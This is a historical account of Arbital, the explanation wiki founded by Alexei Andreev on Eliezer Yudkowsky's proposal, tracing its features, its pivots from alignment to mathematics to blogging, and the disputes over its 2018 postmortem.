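# Arbital and Alexei Andreev's postmortem: why the alignment wiki failed and what became of its pages

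## What Arbital was meant to do, and its first year (2014 to 2015)

Arbital was a website run by a start-up of the same name. Its makers wanted to do for explanations what Wikipedia had done for facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, proposed it in 2014. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, founded the company in January 2015 and was winding it up three years later. They hoped that people trying to understand a hard subject would go to one website and find an explanation suited to what they already knew, and that in time people would settle their arguments there too.

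Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and in 2009 founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. In 2015 MIRI's researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, even when the systems are very capable. MIRI was small. Its core research team grew from three people to six that year, on contributions of about $1.6 million, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016).

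Arbital, a failed start-up, matters to AI alignment because AI safety was the subject its founders most wanted to explain, and because Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment, which are now on LessWrong. The main source for its history is Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, which he posted on LessWrong on 30 January 2018. He warned that his memory for dates was poor, though Yudkowsky and two later colleagues reviewed the text. Arbital's blog posts and help pages allow a few checks on his account.

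### The problem Yudkowsky saw

In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been trying to explain complicated subjects since he was 15 and had failed more often than he succeeded. He partly blamed his tools, which were long essays and later series of interlinked blog posts, and he thought little else online was any better.

Yudkowsky's example was Wikipedia, where anyone can find the population of Melbourne in seconds. But someone who wants to understand Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, finds equations that an ordinary reader will struggle to follow. He did not blame Wikipedia for this, because the encyclopedia format was never suited to teaching one subject to many kinds of reader. An explanation that works for a computer programmer would confuse a high-school student who is good at mathematics, and one written for the student would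 bore a mathematician.

Yudkowsky argued that writing several versions of each Wikipedia article would make the site harder to navigate unless something else changed as well, because people find articles by searching for the obvious name. Accessible explanations are therefore scattered around the internet, and a reader who hits an unknown word has to search again and may get stuck on the next page too. The only systematic solution he could point to was a series of college courses, with textbooks that assume the student has taken all the earlier ones. In *Arbital*, the site's page about itself, Andreev (2015) added that Khan Academy and Better Explained had some great explanations, but outsiders could not contribute to them.

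Yudkowsky was also unhappy with how people argue online. They now look up facts like Melbourne's population instead of arguing about them, but they still restart disputes about less settled questions on one site after another. He wanted each argument to happen once, with all its branches recorded in one place and some indication of who believed what. He called this a considerably harder problem than explanation, but saw explanation as a step towards it, since someone arguing about probability could at least link to one page on Bayes that served every reader.

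### The five-part plan

Andreev did not understand the whole idea until about the summer of 2015. In the postmortem, he listed five problems the team had to solve, roughly in sequence but partly in parallel: explanations, debate, notifications, rating and karma.

Solving explanations meant having pages that each taught one concept, and software that arranged those pages in a reading order for each reader. Andreev thought success at this stage might already make Arbital the next Wikipedia, "or at least a much better Quora" (a question-and-answer site).

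For debate, the team wanted blogging, comments on every kind of page, and high-quality discussion in one central place. In *fixing online discussion*, a page he last edited in January 2016, Andreev imagined a world in which people argue only once about whether vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2. Everyone who raised the question afterwards would find the answer and the reasoning on Arbital. He wrote that Arbital "will settle unresolved questions". This was the boldest part of the plan, and Wikipedia was of limited use as a model for it. Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia* observed that checking against reliable sources works for a country's population but does not help with controversial topics. The team needed some other way to decide whose answer should stand, and they had left that to the last two items on the list.

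Notifications came in between, and at a minimum they would alert readers to a reply or a new article, and writers to a comment or a proposed edit. Arbital's *information hub* describes a much larger system where users could subscribe to topics as broad as mathematics or as narrow as a single typeface, set the strength of each interest, and mark topics they never wanted to see. The software would use these settings to predict what each person would want to read.

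Rating meant working out which pages, explanations and comments were good, in a way that people could not easily game. Andreev thought that if this worked, Arbital could replace Yelp, the review site for local businesses. Both his model and his target was StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. He objected that the people with the lowest standards cast most of the votes there, and that every vote counts the same.

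The last item, karma, was a score for users instead of pages. The team had to decide what a high score would allow someone to do, and whether standing in mathematics should count in art. They tentatively proposed "dominion", which would give people with proven expertise more influence within their own field. Arbital's staff argued that disputes between editors on Wikipedia often end up with a well-meaning administrator who knows little about the subject.

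At the end of the first year, Arbital had very little of this beyond basic comments and subscriptions. The work had gone into explanations.

### How the site worked

Arbital's pages formed a hierarchy. *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) gave the example of arithmetic, a parent page whose children are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, each a necessary part of the whole. Tags linked pages that were more loosely related. A chapter of a chemistry textbook would be a child of the book's page, while a review of the book would only be tagged with the book.

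Arbital supplemented the page hierarchy with requisites, which were concepts that a page taught or assumed. Any page could serve as a requisite. Arbital's page on requisites lists three states that the software could store for each user and concept, "not known", "known" and "wanted". Every concept began as not known. Readers could mark a page as understood at the bottom, and questionnaires recorded what they wanted to learn. Authors declared what each page required and what it taught.

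A lens was an alternative version of a page, on its own tab, for readers with a different background. The primary lens was for the page's most likely readers. Under the guidelines in Arbital's page on lenses, that meant notation and jargon for an advanced concept such as a partially ordered set, and plainer language for addition. Someone who thought an article was beyond repair could leave it alone and write a competing lens, which could become the primary one if readers preferred it. Under the same guidelines, writers who merely disagreed with a page's conclusion were supposed to use the voting feature or a separate page instead of a lens.

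When a reader hovered over a link, a summary of the linked page popped up. If that page had several lenses, the reader could choose among their summaries and might learn enough to keep reading without leaving the original page.

The learning path tied these parts together. Arbital's page on paths describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. List the requisites the reader wants to learn.
2. Strike out the ones the reader already knows.
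3. For each one left, pick a page that teaches it and add that page to the path.
4. Look up what those pages themselves require, and go back to step 2 with that list.
5. Flatten the resulting tree into a single sequence, so that a page teaching a concept always comes before the pages that need it.

When several pages taught the same requisite, a scoring function chose between them, preferring the page with fewer requirements if other things were equal. If two pages required each other, the software broke the cycle arbitrarily.

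Andreev's example in *Arbital features* is a page on integrals, which measure such things as the area under a curve. The page lists derivatives, or rates of change, among its requisites. Suppose a reader opens it knowing neither derivatives nor limits. She sees from the requisite list that she is missing derivatives and goes to that page. The primary page defines a derivative with limits and heavy notation, but a second tab has a lens, which explains the same concept with plenty of pictures and the tangent, the straight line that just touches a curve at a point. She reads the lens, marks derivatives as known and goes back to integrals.

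The path procedure could make the same choice for her. The page that requires limits would add a page on limits to the path at step 4. A tangent lens that taught derivatives without requiring limits would not, so it would have an advantage in the scoring. A friend of hers who already knew limits might get the formal page from the same starting address. Arbital's *Google Maps for knowledge* gives a similar example from AI safety, in which readers who could follow mathematical notation would see the technical details.

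All of this depended on authors, because the software could only follow links that people had declared and could only choose between pages if a concept had more than one. Lenses and requisites were in place by the end of 2015, but most of the work on paths came in 2016.

### From refusal to private beta

When Yudkowsky first described the idea, around the summer of 2014, Andreev understood it only vaguely, as software for mapping knowledge, something like a giant mind map without the graphics. He looked for earlier attempts and found what the postmortem calls "a huge graveyard of projects". Most had been hobbies and a few looked serious, but as far as he could tell none had succeeded. He could not see what made Yudkowsky's version different, and he turned it down.

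Andreev changed his mind in early January 2015, tired of looking for a decent start-up idea and not finding one. He still saw a lot of red flags in the plan, but he reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good track record, so there was probably something in it. At worst, he would have built a tool that was useful only to Yudkowsky. He got in touch, Yudkowsky was still interested, and they started. Andreev intended the project to be a for-profit consumer company from the start.

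Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky said that he filed requests for fine-tuning and "Alexei actually does it instead of strangling me". Andreev expected to spend a few months coding a minimum viable product, the smallest version that could test whether people wanted Arbital. As he understood more of the vision, the date moved back more than once, and the delays worried him more than they worried Yudkowsky.

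Around April he showed people what he had. It was sparse and not pretty, so he spent most of the time explaining the idea. People told him it seemed interesting but perhaps not for them.

Development continued regardless. Andreev built a question-and-answer system, which was hard to test because nobody was there to ask or answer questions. He also built private domains, which gave a group its own closed copy of Arbital. Later in the year Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document describing Arbital and why it was different and necessary, but he had not published it when the postmortem appeared.

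In the last weeks before launch, Andreev brought in Greg Schwartz, a user interface designer. Over a few sessions they simplified every screen, and Schwartz kept pressing him to drop features. Another friend helped with fonts and colours. The work took about a month, and users later praised the look of the site.

Arbital opened to MIRI as a private beta in December 2015. Arbital's announcement, *Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds*, called it an alpha version and said its feature list was about 20% complete. The first subject area was "Value Alignment Theory", and the first users were mostly AI safety researchers from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and similar organisations.

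In *Easier, better, faster, brighter*, a blog post from the start of 2016, the Arbital team called the reception "very positive", told readers to expect more alignment content from MIRI, and planned a public launch by the end of March. But Andreev recalled in the postmortem that many months went by before anyone at MIRI besides Yudkowsky began to use the site, and then only slowly. Both accounts can be true, since praising a new site takes a colleague much less effort than writing for it. Andreev's later account deserves more weight on how much the site was used, because the blog post was company publicity from a few weeks after launch.

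MIRI's researchers had another place to write, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site for technical discussion of alignment that the institute had launched earlier in 2015. By Bourgon's count, they and their collaborators published 139 top-level posts there that year.

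## From mathematics pages to closure (2016 to 2017)

In January 2016 the team still planned to lead with AI safety, and an Arbital blog post that month predicted that the site would rapidly become the best place to learn about and discuss the subject. By August, Andreev had rewritten the page describing the site, which now offered "crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations". He listed other subjects that would follow, ranging from computer science to e-sports, but did not mention AI safety among them.

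### Why mathematics

Arbital's founders were still interested in AI safety, but, as Andreev explained in *Arbital postmortem*, they wanted to build the next Wikipedia. They reasoned that a site with only AI safety articles, most of them by Yudkowsky, would never become that, because the public would not use it and few people would accept what they read on it. They thought the platform needed a reputation first, and mathematics seemed a good way to earn one.

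People also had little to argue about in mathematics. Eric Bruylant, who had experience of Wikipedia's community and looked after Arbital's volunteers part-time, excluded even biographies of mathematicians and the history of mathematical ideas in *Arbital scope* (Bruylant, 2016), because almost any topic other than mathematics had more potential for controversy. People could draft pages on other subjects, but nobody else would find them in a search. This was a long way from settling unresolved questions, but the team expected to widen the scope once it had the features and community to handle more topics.

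Andreev recalled that Arbital shifted to mathematics after two programmers, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, joined him in April 2016, but the shift probably began a little earlier. Arbital's early 2016 blog post *Some men just want to watch the world learn* added mathematics as an official subject alongside value alignment. The public launch had by then slipped from the end of March to the end of April. The next post, *To math explanations and beyond!*, announced that one of the new programmers had become a co-founder and the other the first engineer. By then the team was working to make Arbital the best platform for explaining mathematics.

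### Many readers wanted, few writers found

When the team described a website of intuitive maths explanations, many people said they wanted one. Andreev eventually realised that they wanted to read it, and that almost none of them would spend time writing for it.

To recruit writers, the team held a writing party with snacks and maths jokes, contacted forums and many individuals, and ran a Slack group chat where contributors could talk to the developers. Yudkowsky promoted the site on Facebook. According to *Author's guide to Arbital* (Andreev, 2016), anyone with an account could create a page, which stayed unlisted until its author submitted it and the site's maths community accepted it, usually after some feedback. After a few good edits, a writer could edit most pages directly, though a reviewer still checked the changes.

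Those who came to the writing party seem to have enjoyed it. On the Dedekind's Army blog, a volunteer praised the feedback and the people, promised to keep putting lecture notes on Arbital after each class, and suggested holding another party.

At its peak, Arbital had about a dozen regular users who came back each week to write a few pages. Andreev recalled, though he wasn't certain, that between 50 and 200 people a day read the site, most of them redirected from an older essay by Yudkowsky on Bayes' theorem. The best pages still covered a decent range of topics. Bruylant (2016), in *Featured math content*, picked out pages on derivatives, partially ordered sets and uncountability, the idea that some infinite collections are too large to list.

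The shortage of writers also delayed the software. The team spent much of 2016 on requisites, the links Arbital used to build a reading order for each person, and Yudkowsky was consistently dissatisfied with the results. They were tuning the system on about 30 pages. A dozen people writing a few pages a week could produce that many in about a week, but mostly as separate articles on whatever interested them. To test the reading orders properly, the team needed a dense cluster of pages that taught the same concepts to different readers, and very little of the site was written that way.

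Andreev first publicly explained the shortage in *What's up with Arbital?*, a status report he posted on LessWrong on 29 March 2017. He argued that writing an explanation takes far longer than answering a question on a site like StackExchange and brings less instant credit. He estimated that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. He had considered paying for explanations but decided that this would not scale.

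One reader replied that it did not have to, because Arbital could pay for a first batch of pages on popular subjects and use those to attract volunteers. This seems fair, at least about cost. At $50 an hour, a hundred explanations of that length would have cost $50,000, which Arbital could have afforded after August 2016, though finding enough good writers would have been harder.

### The Bayes guide

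The team's showcase was Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule, in which readers answered questions about their background and were given a route through the pages to suit them. Yudkowsky used the guide to announce Arbital publicly for the first time, and the reception was enthusiastic.

The guide ended with a short survey. According to Arbital's blog, 77% of those who answered wanted to learn other topics in a similar way, and 90% would definitely or probably send the guide to a friend who wanted to learn the rule. Only 62% said they understood Arbital's core features by the end. Arbital did not say how many people answered, and a survey at the end of a guide will mostly miss readers who gave up.

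Much of the later traffic to the Arbital guide came from Yudkowsky's older essay, which had a notice at the top calling the guide "vastly improved" and urging visitors to read it instead. *Back to Basics* (2018), a blog post, quotes the notice. The blogger had gone looking for the essay on a friend's behalf, read the guide, and liked its tailoring and diagrams.

None of this could show whether Arbital's format worked. Yudkowsky was already a popular explainer, and most of the readers had come looking for something he had written. His new guide changed both the text and the format, so readers who preferred it to the old essay might have been responding to either. The team could have separated the two by showing some readers a single fixed version of the same pages, or by publishing an ordinary writer's guide in the same format. They revised the guide over several months and improved reader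 retention, but that only compares one version of a Yudkowsky guide with another. Andreev could not tell how much of the guide's success was due to the format. He also pointed out that readers could not tell when they had been spared a worse explanation.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote a second long guide, on logarithms. The team hoped that a steady supply of such guides would slowly build an audience. But each one took a long time to write, and very few people could write that well and were free to do it without pay.

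### The investors and the break with Yudkowsky

In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors in a pre-seed round, a start-up's first small round of outside funding. A few of the investors knew Andreev personally, but most invested because of Yudkowsky.

Arbital's business plan was to build something valuable, attract a very large number of users and then find a way to make money from them. Many consumer start-ups begin this way, but Arbital could expect no income until it attracted those users, which it was already failing to do. Andreev later told a reader that the team had planned to make a lot of money, but that the steps between what they were building and any revenue were "too indirect / too far".

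Around the time of the funding round, the team stopped taking direction from Yudkowsky, whom most of the investors had backed. He was officially an adviser, but for about a year and a half he had decided which features to build and how they should work, and he frequently overruled the others when they wanted to do something their own way. Andreev granted that Yudkowsky always had a decent reason, but thought that both sides often had a case.

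The arrangement was also slow. The programmers could not predict what Yudkowsky would want next, and he was busy and not in the office every day, so they often had to wait for him. Andreev said Yudkowsky was still the only person making serious use of the product, even though it had a dozen regular writers. Presumably Andreev meant that the volunteers wrote ordinary pages and only Yudkowsky used the more elaborate features. Yudkowsky was therefore the only source of feedback on many of those features.

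Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar decided to choose what to build themselves and to consult Yudkowsky occasionally on specific points. This ended the waiting, but it left nobody in sole charge of the product. All three therefore debated every feature down to small details, and it took them a while to get their speed back.

### Claims, and an offer to LessWrong

The team's first big decision, made after about a month of deliberation, was to give up on mathematics. The maths project was going badly, though Andreev did not think it was hopeless and the team still had ideas to try. He also doubted that a site built for maths explanations could easily become a site for debate, which had always seemed to him the more important part. The team would skip explanations and go straight to discussion.

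The new design centred on claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Users voted on a claim by giving either a probability or a degree of agreement. Bloggers would write their posts on Arbital and create a claim for each main point. For example, if one blogger argued that vitamin D3 is a better supplement than vitamin D2 and made that a claim, a second blogger who disagreed a month later could include the same claim in her own post. Readers of either post would then see the same votes and discussion.

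This was looser than the argument tree some followers had hoped for, in which every assertion would branch into supporting and opposing arguments, then rebuttals, and so on. The team had ruled out such trees almost from the start because they are hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain. Andreev thought claims were moderately successful. One of his favourite results was a page for the predictions of Slate Star Codex, a popular blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

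The team aimed the new version at rationalists, the community that had grown up around LessWrong. The timing looked good because LessWrong had been in decline for years. Late in 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, argued that the decline had left the community without a common place to talk. In December the team put Arbital forward. In the public announcement, they said that replacing LessWrong was "not an explicit goal", but that if the community wanted to move over together, they would support this by importing LessWrong's archives.

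The offer was odd because most of the community could not yet join the main discussion area, Arbital Labs. Anyone could create pages and vote on claims, but the team admitted people to Labs by invitation. It feared an "Eternal September", in which newcomers arrive faster than a community can teach them its norms, and preferred to grow slowly until it had a system for promoting good posts and keeping bad ones out of the way. By default, readers could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve.

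The precautions made it harder for people to take part. One LessWrong user described seeing Rogstad share one of his own Arbital posts on Facebook. Arbital offered no comment box, so the user replied on Facebook. In March 2017, others still believed the site was invitation-only. Some of its index pages also took up to 30 seconds to load. Andreev conceded that the team had worried about trolls "somewhat prematurely", but he thought the bigger problem was that they had never decided what they wanted visitors to do.

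Rationalist bloggers, meanwhile, gave the project only mild support.

### Burnout and the split

At the beginning of 2017, Andreev could not work at all. He apologised to the team and spent a month playing video games.

He came back believing that almost everyone he knew wanted better online debate but hardly any of them would work for it, just as with the maths pages. He had expected more help from rationalists in particular and was upset not to get it, though he recognised the same reluctance in himself. He concluded that Arbital should stop asking people to take up a new activity and give them a better tool for something they already did, such as blogging. It could try to improve discussion once it had users.

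Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep working on claims. They and Andreev considered running both projects side by side, with Salamon mediating, but Rogstad and Zolayvar eventually left and Andreev took Arbital on alone.

Andreev announced the change in a status report in March. He wrote that maths had failed because it lacked writers, and that debate had failed because the problem was very complicated and the team had disagreed and moved too slowly. People could keep using the old site, where Yudkowsky was still writing about alignment. Andreev was starting again with a blogging platform, and he promised only that it would be very good.

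The reaction was sceptical. One reader predicted that Andreev would end up with another Tumblr, the microblogging service, and be no closer to the original goal. The reader cited Medium, a publishing platform that had recently laid off about a third of its staff after its own ambitions fell through. Andreev answered that the old approach had been to work out how truth-seeking conversations should go, build a platform for them and then try to make it grow. He said growth was hard because only people who already wanted such conversations would come, so he now meant to grow first and improve the conversations later. He also said he was building the new platform because it would help with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). When a reader questioned how a microblogging service could do that, he replied that it was only the first step, and that later steps would slowly converge on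 the original vision for Arbital.

### Arbital 2.0

Andreev rewrote the software from scratch because the old code was full of features that nobody needed. He described Arbital 2.0 as "Tumblr for mathematicians", though he wanted it to become a general social network that could compete with Facebook.

The main feature of Arbital 2.0 was the channel. One person could run a separate channel for each topic, in Andreev's case improv theatre, AI, scuba diving and the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and others would subscribe only to the ones they liked. On Facebook, by contrast, a post goes to all of a person's friends, whatever their interests. A popular channel could grow into a community by accepting posts from its readers.

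He planned to start with mathematicians because hardly any good blogging software supported LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas. Most of these mathematicians also blogged about other things, so they would have a reason to open more channels. People who did not want to bore their Facebook friends with a hobby would join next. He would then return to the original list, from explanations to karma.

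Andreev emailed more than a hundred maths bloggers, and a good number replied enthusiastically. The team had trusted similar enthusiasm in 2016, but the people who praised the idea of maths explanations then wrote none. These replies were better evidence, because the bloggers already wrote regularly and only had to switch software. Nobody knows how many would have switched. Andreev had built about 70% of the new software when he stopped.

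Around the summer of 2017, Andreev began having trouble working. He still believed in the plan, but he often sat down to code and could not. His best guess is that he had burnt out again. He struggled on and off for the rest of the year before admitting that the project did not have enough momentum to succeed. He did not give lack of money as a reason.

By then LessWrong had another successor, LessWrong 2.0, a donation-funded rebuild of the old forum that opened in public beta on 20 September 2017. Oliver Habryka, who did most of the programming, had worked at Arbital earlier that year. He had put off working on LessWrong for some months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the same problems. Rogstad helped him with the architecture and donated $10,000.

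In January 2018 Andreev was shutting down the company and preparing to hand its software to MIRI. He said he was not continuing because he was exhausted and because Arbital 2.0 no longer obviously helped with AI safety. The team had turned to mathematics in 2016 because it thought a site about alignment alone would lack credibility. Andreev believed that this had changed, and that both AI safety and MIRI's research had become more respectable. He wrote that if he ever worked on such a project again, he would build an explanation website for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety.

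## The 2018 postmortem: its lessons and the disputes over them

In March 2017 a reader of *What's up with Arbital?* asked Andreev for a post-mortem of at least a couple of thousand words, covering the project's history and the hypotheses the team had tested. Ten months later, when most of the events were more than a year old, he posted *Arbital postmortem*. It tells the story in order, in chapters numbered 0 to 5. In paragraphs headed "Reflection", Andreev judges what he did and explains what he would do now. The post ends with miscellaneous advice, including several complaints about lawyers.

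Andreev's postmortem recounts Arbital's history but mostly leaves out the hypotheses Arbital was testing. The reader who added the post to LessWrong's curated list asked for more about them, and several other readers finished it still unsure what Arbital was. Much of the best criticism is in the comments, where Yudkowsky also replied.

### Testing demand

Throughout 2015 Andreev and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to look for users. Andreev wanted to release a small version quickly and learn from the people who tried it. Yudkowsky thought people could not give useful feedback until they had seen and used the product, so the team should first build the best tool for one workflow. He also said he could tell when they were building it correctly and could bring in users as soon as it was ready.

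Andreev wrote in the postmortem that he should have taken a third course and spent a month or two drawing detailed mock-ups of the screens, printing them and showing them to potential users and to Yudkowsky. He never did, partly because he disliked making mock-ups and partly because the real product always seemed a month or two away.

Mock-ups would have helped people understand what Arbital was, which was a difficulty, but they probably would not have revealed the shortage of writers. People who heard the idea described already said they wanted it, and seeing a mock-up of a well-designed page on logarithms would not have made them more likely to notice that they would never write one.

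One commenter with start-up experience suggested more direct tests. Before building any software, the team could have asked people to write something, to see whether they would do it for free. To test whether Arbital's way of reading was better, it could have hand-coded a plain website around one author's text in about a week, without any editing tools. It could also have put up a single guide and asked readers to sign up for a newsletter or donate, to see if they wanted more.

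Another commenter said that the team had found evidence against its main assumption every time it looked at what users did, and had spent a lot to get it. Andreev answered that a working product would have let them try many things, though he admitted that they tried only a few.

The writing test looks like the best of these, as long as people actually had to write. Only asking whether they would write might have misled the team. At least one person the team approached in 2016 said he would think about it, and later admitted he had felt some social pressure to be enthusiastic.

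Yudkowsky's position had some support too. A commenter who was building a start-up argued that an early release is a useful test only if its failure would persuade the founders to stop. If they could always reply that the important parts were missing, they would learn little from it. Andreev conceded that Arbital was never ready enough to test Yudkowsky's claim that he could bring in users, and that waiting might have been better, given how things ended.

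Andreev was more certain that building for Yudkowsky had been a mistake. The investor Paul Graham had written that a start-up may begin by building for just one user. Andreev thought this worked only if that person used the product heavily and resembled the intended later users. Yudkowsky met neither condition. He did not use some of the features he had asked for, and very few people write explanations as long and complex as his. The closest group Andreev could think of was people who write college textbooks.

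Andreev's main regret was not going after users "greedily", by taking whichever ones he could get instead of following the five-part plan in order. He thought the team should have stopped most development in 2016 and looked for writers, ideally bloggers who would bring their readers with them. But nobody on the team had experience recruiting users, or much liked doing it.

### Why so few people wrote

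Qiaochu Yuan, who had felt pressure to be enthusiastic, never made more than a few minor edits to Arbital. He had the time and willingness to explain mathematics, and on Math StackExchange he found writing "if anything too easy and addictive".

Yuan explained the difference in a comment on the postmortem. On Math StackExchange, somebody asks a question, he answers it, and he soon gets votes or thanks. He knows from the question what to write about and what the reader is confused about. Writing for Arbital seemed to him more like writing for Wikipedia, where he would have to choose the topic himself, would not know whom he was helping, and would get no credit.

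He also disliked writing a long sequence of modular explanations. If he wrote only a few of the pages, readers would first have to understand other people's pages, which he had not checked. He might also have to follow another writer's approach when he thought he had a better one. If he wrote the whole sequence, he would have to keep all the earlier pages in mind while imagining how an unknown reader would understand the next one. He wrote that he would have felt differently if someone had asked him to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

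This second complaint is more damaging to Arbital because it concerns the feature that was supposed to make the site better than Wikipedia. The more freely the software could arrange different people's pages for each reader, the less a writer knew about what that reader had just read. Better rewards might have persuaded Yuan to put up with that, but would not have made the writing easier. Andreev replied that he now saw even more clearly why collaborative explanations could not easily work.

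Another commenter asked how Wikipedia could work in that case, since its writers are also mostly anonymous to their readers and also have to choose their own topics. Andreev thought Wikipedia pages were easier to start or improve, because Arbital's pages had to teach and be readable, which was a higher bar. Others suggested that the wish to correct a mistake draws people to Wikipedia, or that its early editors faced much looser citation standards.

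Jan, the seventh registered user of Czech Wikipedia and a founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter, gave the fullest answer. He had watched several attempts to compete with Wikipedia, such as Google's Knol, and had expected every one to fail. In his experience a dedicated group of volunteers wrote most of the encyclopedia, and he rejected the popular idea that random visitors did. The volunteers kept going from day to day because they worked with one another, saw others improve their edits, and gained responsibility and power. Much of his early work was on norms and procedures, including ways to settle disputes. He found almost none of this "community design" in Andreev's account and thought it was a separate matter from finding users.

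Andreev agreed overall, but pointed out that Bruylant had done some of this work. Jan was perhaps a little harsh on Arbital, whose dozen regulars did enjoy their small community, though a dozen people in a chat group cannot give one another much status.

Yuan wanted thanks from a particular reader, while the editors Jan describes wanted a place among other editors. Arbital planned to provide the first through its question-and-answer system, which was unused, and the second through karma, which it had not yet introduced.

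Lenses made the shortage worse, because each concept could now benefit from several articles. In *Proposal*, a design for combining a forum with a wiki, the essayist Gwern counted Arbital among the failed wikis that allowed parallel versions of a page. He argued that these sites usually have so few active editors that the extra versions achieve nothing and their writers soon abandon them. He was thinking mainly of wikis where people write rival versions because they disagree. Lenses had a different purpose, but they also spread a small number of writers across more articles.

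Andreev put some of the blame on social media. He thought most people with 15 spare minutes would go on Facebook rather than create claims and link them to a blog post. The activity on LessWrong 2.0 had pleasantly surprised him, and he took it as some evidence that people were more willing to work on better discussion than he had thought. He still doubted that most people would do the slower work of building detailed models together, especially without their names attached.

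### Who was in charge

In the postmortem, Andreev concluded that the person running a project should never do anything that does not make sense to them. He had followed a strategy with parts he could not explain and sometimes disagreed with. This slowed him down and kept him from learning from his mistakes, since he could not tell which piece of reasoning had been wrong. He wrote that a founder who cannot make sense of a path should take a different one, even if the first is objectively better. He considered but rejected the lesson that nobody should ever build a product they do not understand, because he would have missed the chance to learn from Yudkowsky.

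Applied strictly, this rule would have kept Andreev from starting Arbital, which he took on without understanding it because he trusted Yudkowsky's record. Yet he still approved of accepting projects from people who are good at thinking of them. These positions are compatible only if the founder first works to understand the project, and Andreev said he would now put much more effort into that. Even so, he recalled many moments when a messy feature of Yudkowsky's suddenly made sense and seemed obvious. A founder who refused everything that did not yet make sense would have built none of those features.

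Andreev also advised giving each area one owner, with one person responsible for the product, one for the business and one for the company as a whole. Arbital's product had no such owner before or after the break with Yudkowsky. A commenter who learned that Yudkowsky had officially been only an adviser asked whether advisers commonly had such far-reaching control over a start-up, and Andreev said they did not.

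Some readers thought the team lacked experience. One suspected that Yudkowsky knew too little about building software products and that the others, if they knew more, had not been assertive enough. Andreev agreed. Another recommended bringing in at least one experienced manager early. Andreev described a similar person as his ideal co-founder, someone outgoing who would rather talk to users than write code.

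### Money

The commenter who had proposed the cheap tests was most surprised that Andreev's long account hardly mentioned money. With money, a company can pay for content and advertising, and can hire someone when a founder burns out. Founders can also judge from revenue whether they have made anything people value. Venture funding suits companies with a small chance of becoming worth a billion dollars. The commenter thought it was a bad fit for Arbital, which should have aimed for an early profit or never raised money.

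That underrates how much the founders hoped for. Another commenter remembered Yudkowsky predicting massive profits, and venture investors look for long shots at something enormous. The timetable was more of a problem. Yudkowsky wanted to finish a complex product before looking for many users, and $300,000 would not have kept a small team going for long. A patient donor might have suited that plan better, while investors' money suited Andreev's wish to find users early. Arbital took investors' money but followed Yudkowsky's plan for most of its life.

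Andreev did not give running out of money as a reason for Arbital's end, though an AI-generated abstract of *Arbital postmortem* on Pablo Stafforini's website says the project ended after using up its seed funding.

### AI safety as the main subject

Andreev came to favor a site about AI safety only at the end, but his other reflections suggest that the team may have been wrong to avoid one even in 2016. He regretted not trying to move the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum onto Arbital once the first version was ready. The forum's users were easy to reach, they were already writing about alignment, and Yudkowsky worked with many of them. The team instead looked for strangers who might start writing about mathematics, which went against what Andreev learned in 2017, that people will mostly do what they are already doing.

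The alignment articles also had admirers. One commenter on the postmortem rated them above *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety. But few people knew about them. A reader who searched LessWrong for links to Arbital found none outside the site's little-read wiki, and another had come across the articles by accident. A third thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers if he had shared his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month, and assumed he was deliberately waiting until the product was finished.

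An alignment site would have been small and hard to justify to investors. MIRI's own researchers had also been slow to use Arbital, so the forum's users might have refused to move. Andreev also cautioned that the real bottleneck was good content and people reading it.

### Whether anyone tried the original idea

When a commenter argued that every version of Arbital had depended on many people creating content, Yudkowsky replied that his design would have given them incentives to do so, but that the project ran out of time before the team built those features. He was blunter with someone who thought Arbital lacked a good story about incentives, writing, "I designed a solution from the start, I'm not stupid." He also wrote that he had never expected the versions the team did build to attract lots of users, and that he had said so.

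Andreev's estimate gives this some support. He guessed that the team had implemented about 15% of the full vision in Yudkowsky's 55-page document. Unambiguous instructions for rebuilding even that much would have taken about 200 pages. The 15% figure is only an impression, and 15% of the features could have been much more or less than 15% of the value. But if the team built most of that 15% in the year and a half or so that it followed Yudkowsky's direction, the rest would have taken more than eight years at the same pace.

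Commenters found it odd that the team had put off the incentives for so long when everything depended on writers. Incentives would most likely have come under rating and karma, the last two of the five problems on the list. One commenter noted that the team had found time to change direction. Two people asked Yudkowsky to describe his solution, and neither got an answer in the thread.

Another reader concluded that Arbital had been too hard to build and so had never really been tried, and asked if someone should try again. Andreev accepted that there was a good case for the reader's conclusion, but thought a second attempt was impossible because the exact design existed only in Yudkowsky's head. The team had looked for someone who thought like Yudkowsky and could work on it full-time, but found nobody. Andreev advised people to start their own projects and borrow from Arbital.

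Habryka, who had worked at Arbital in 2017, said that Yudkowsky's written material was not comprehensive enough to convey what Yudkowsky had in mind. He added that even people who had several long conversations with Yudkowsky would quickly propose things Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. Several readers found this hard to accept. One suggested recording Yudkowsky explaining the design to someone, and another thought that a person who could not write a clear specification should not be running a software project.

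Commenters also disagreed somewhat about how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. One pointed out that the original LessWrong, also built to his specification, had declined until he no longer wanted to use it. Another answered that it had been the hub of a large, active community for years. Both were right, and the record contains no strong reason to assume that the missing 85% would have worked or failed.

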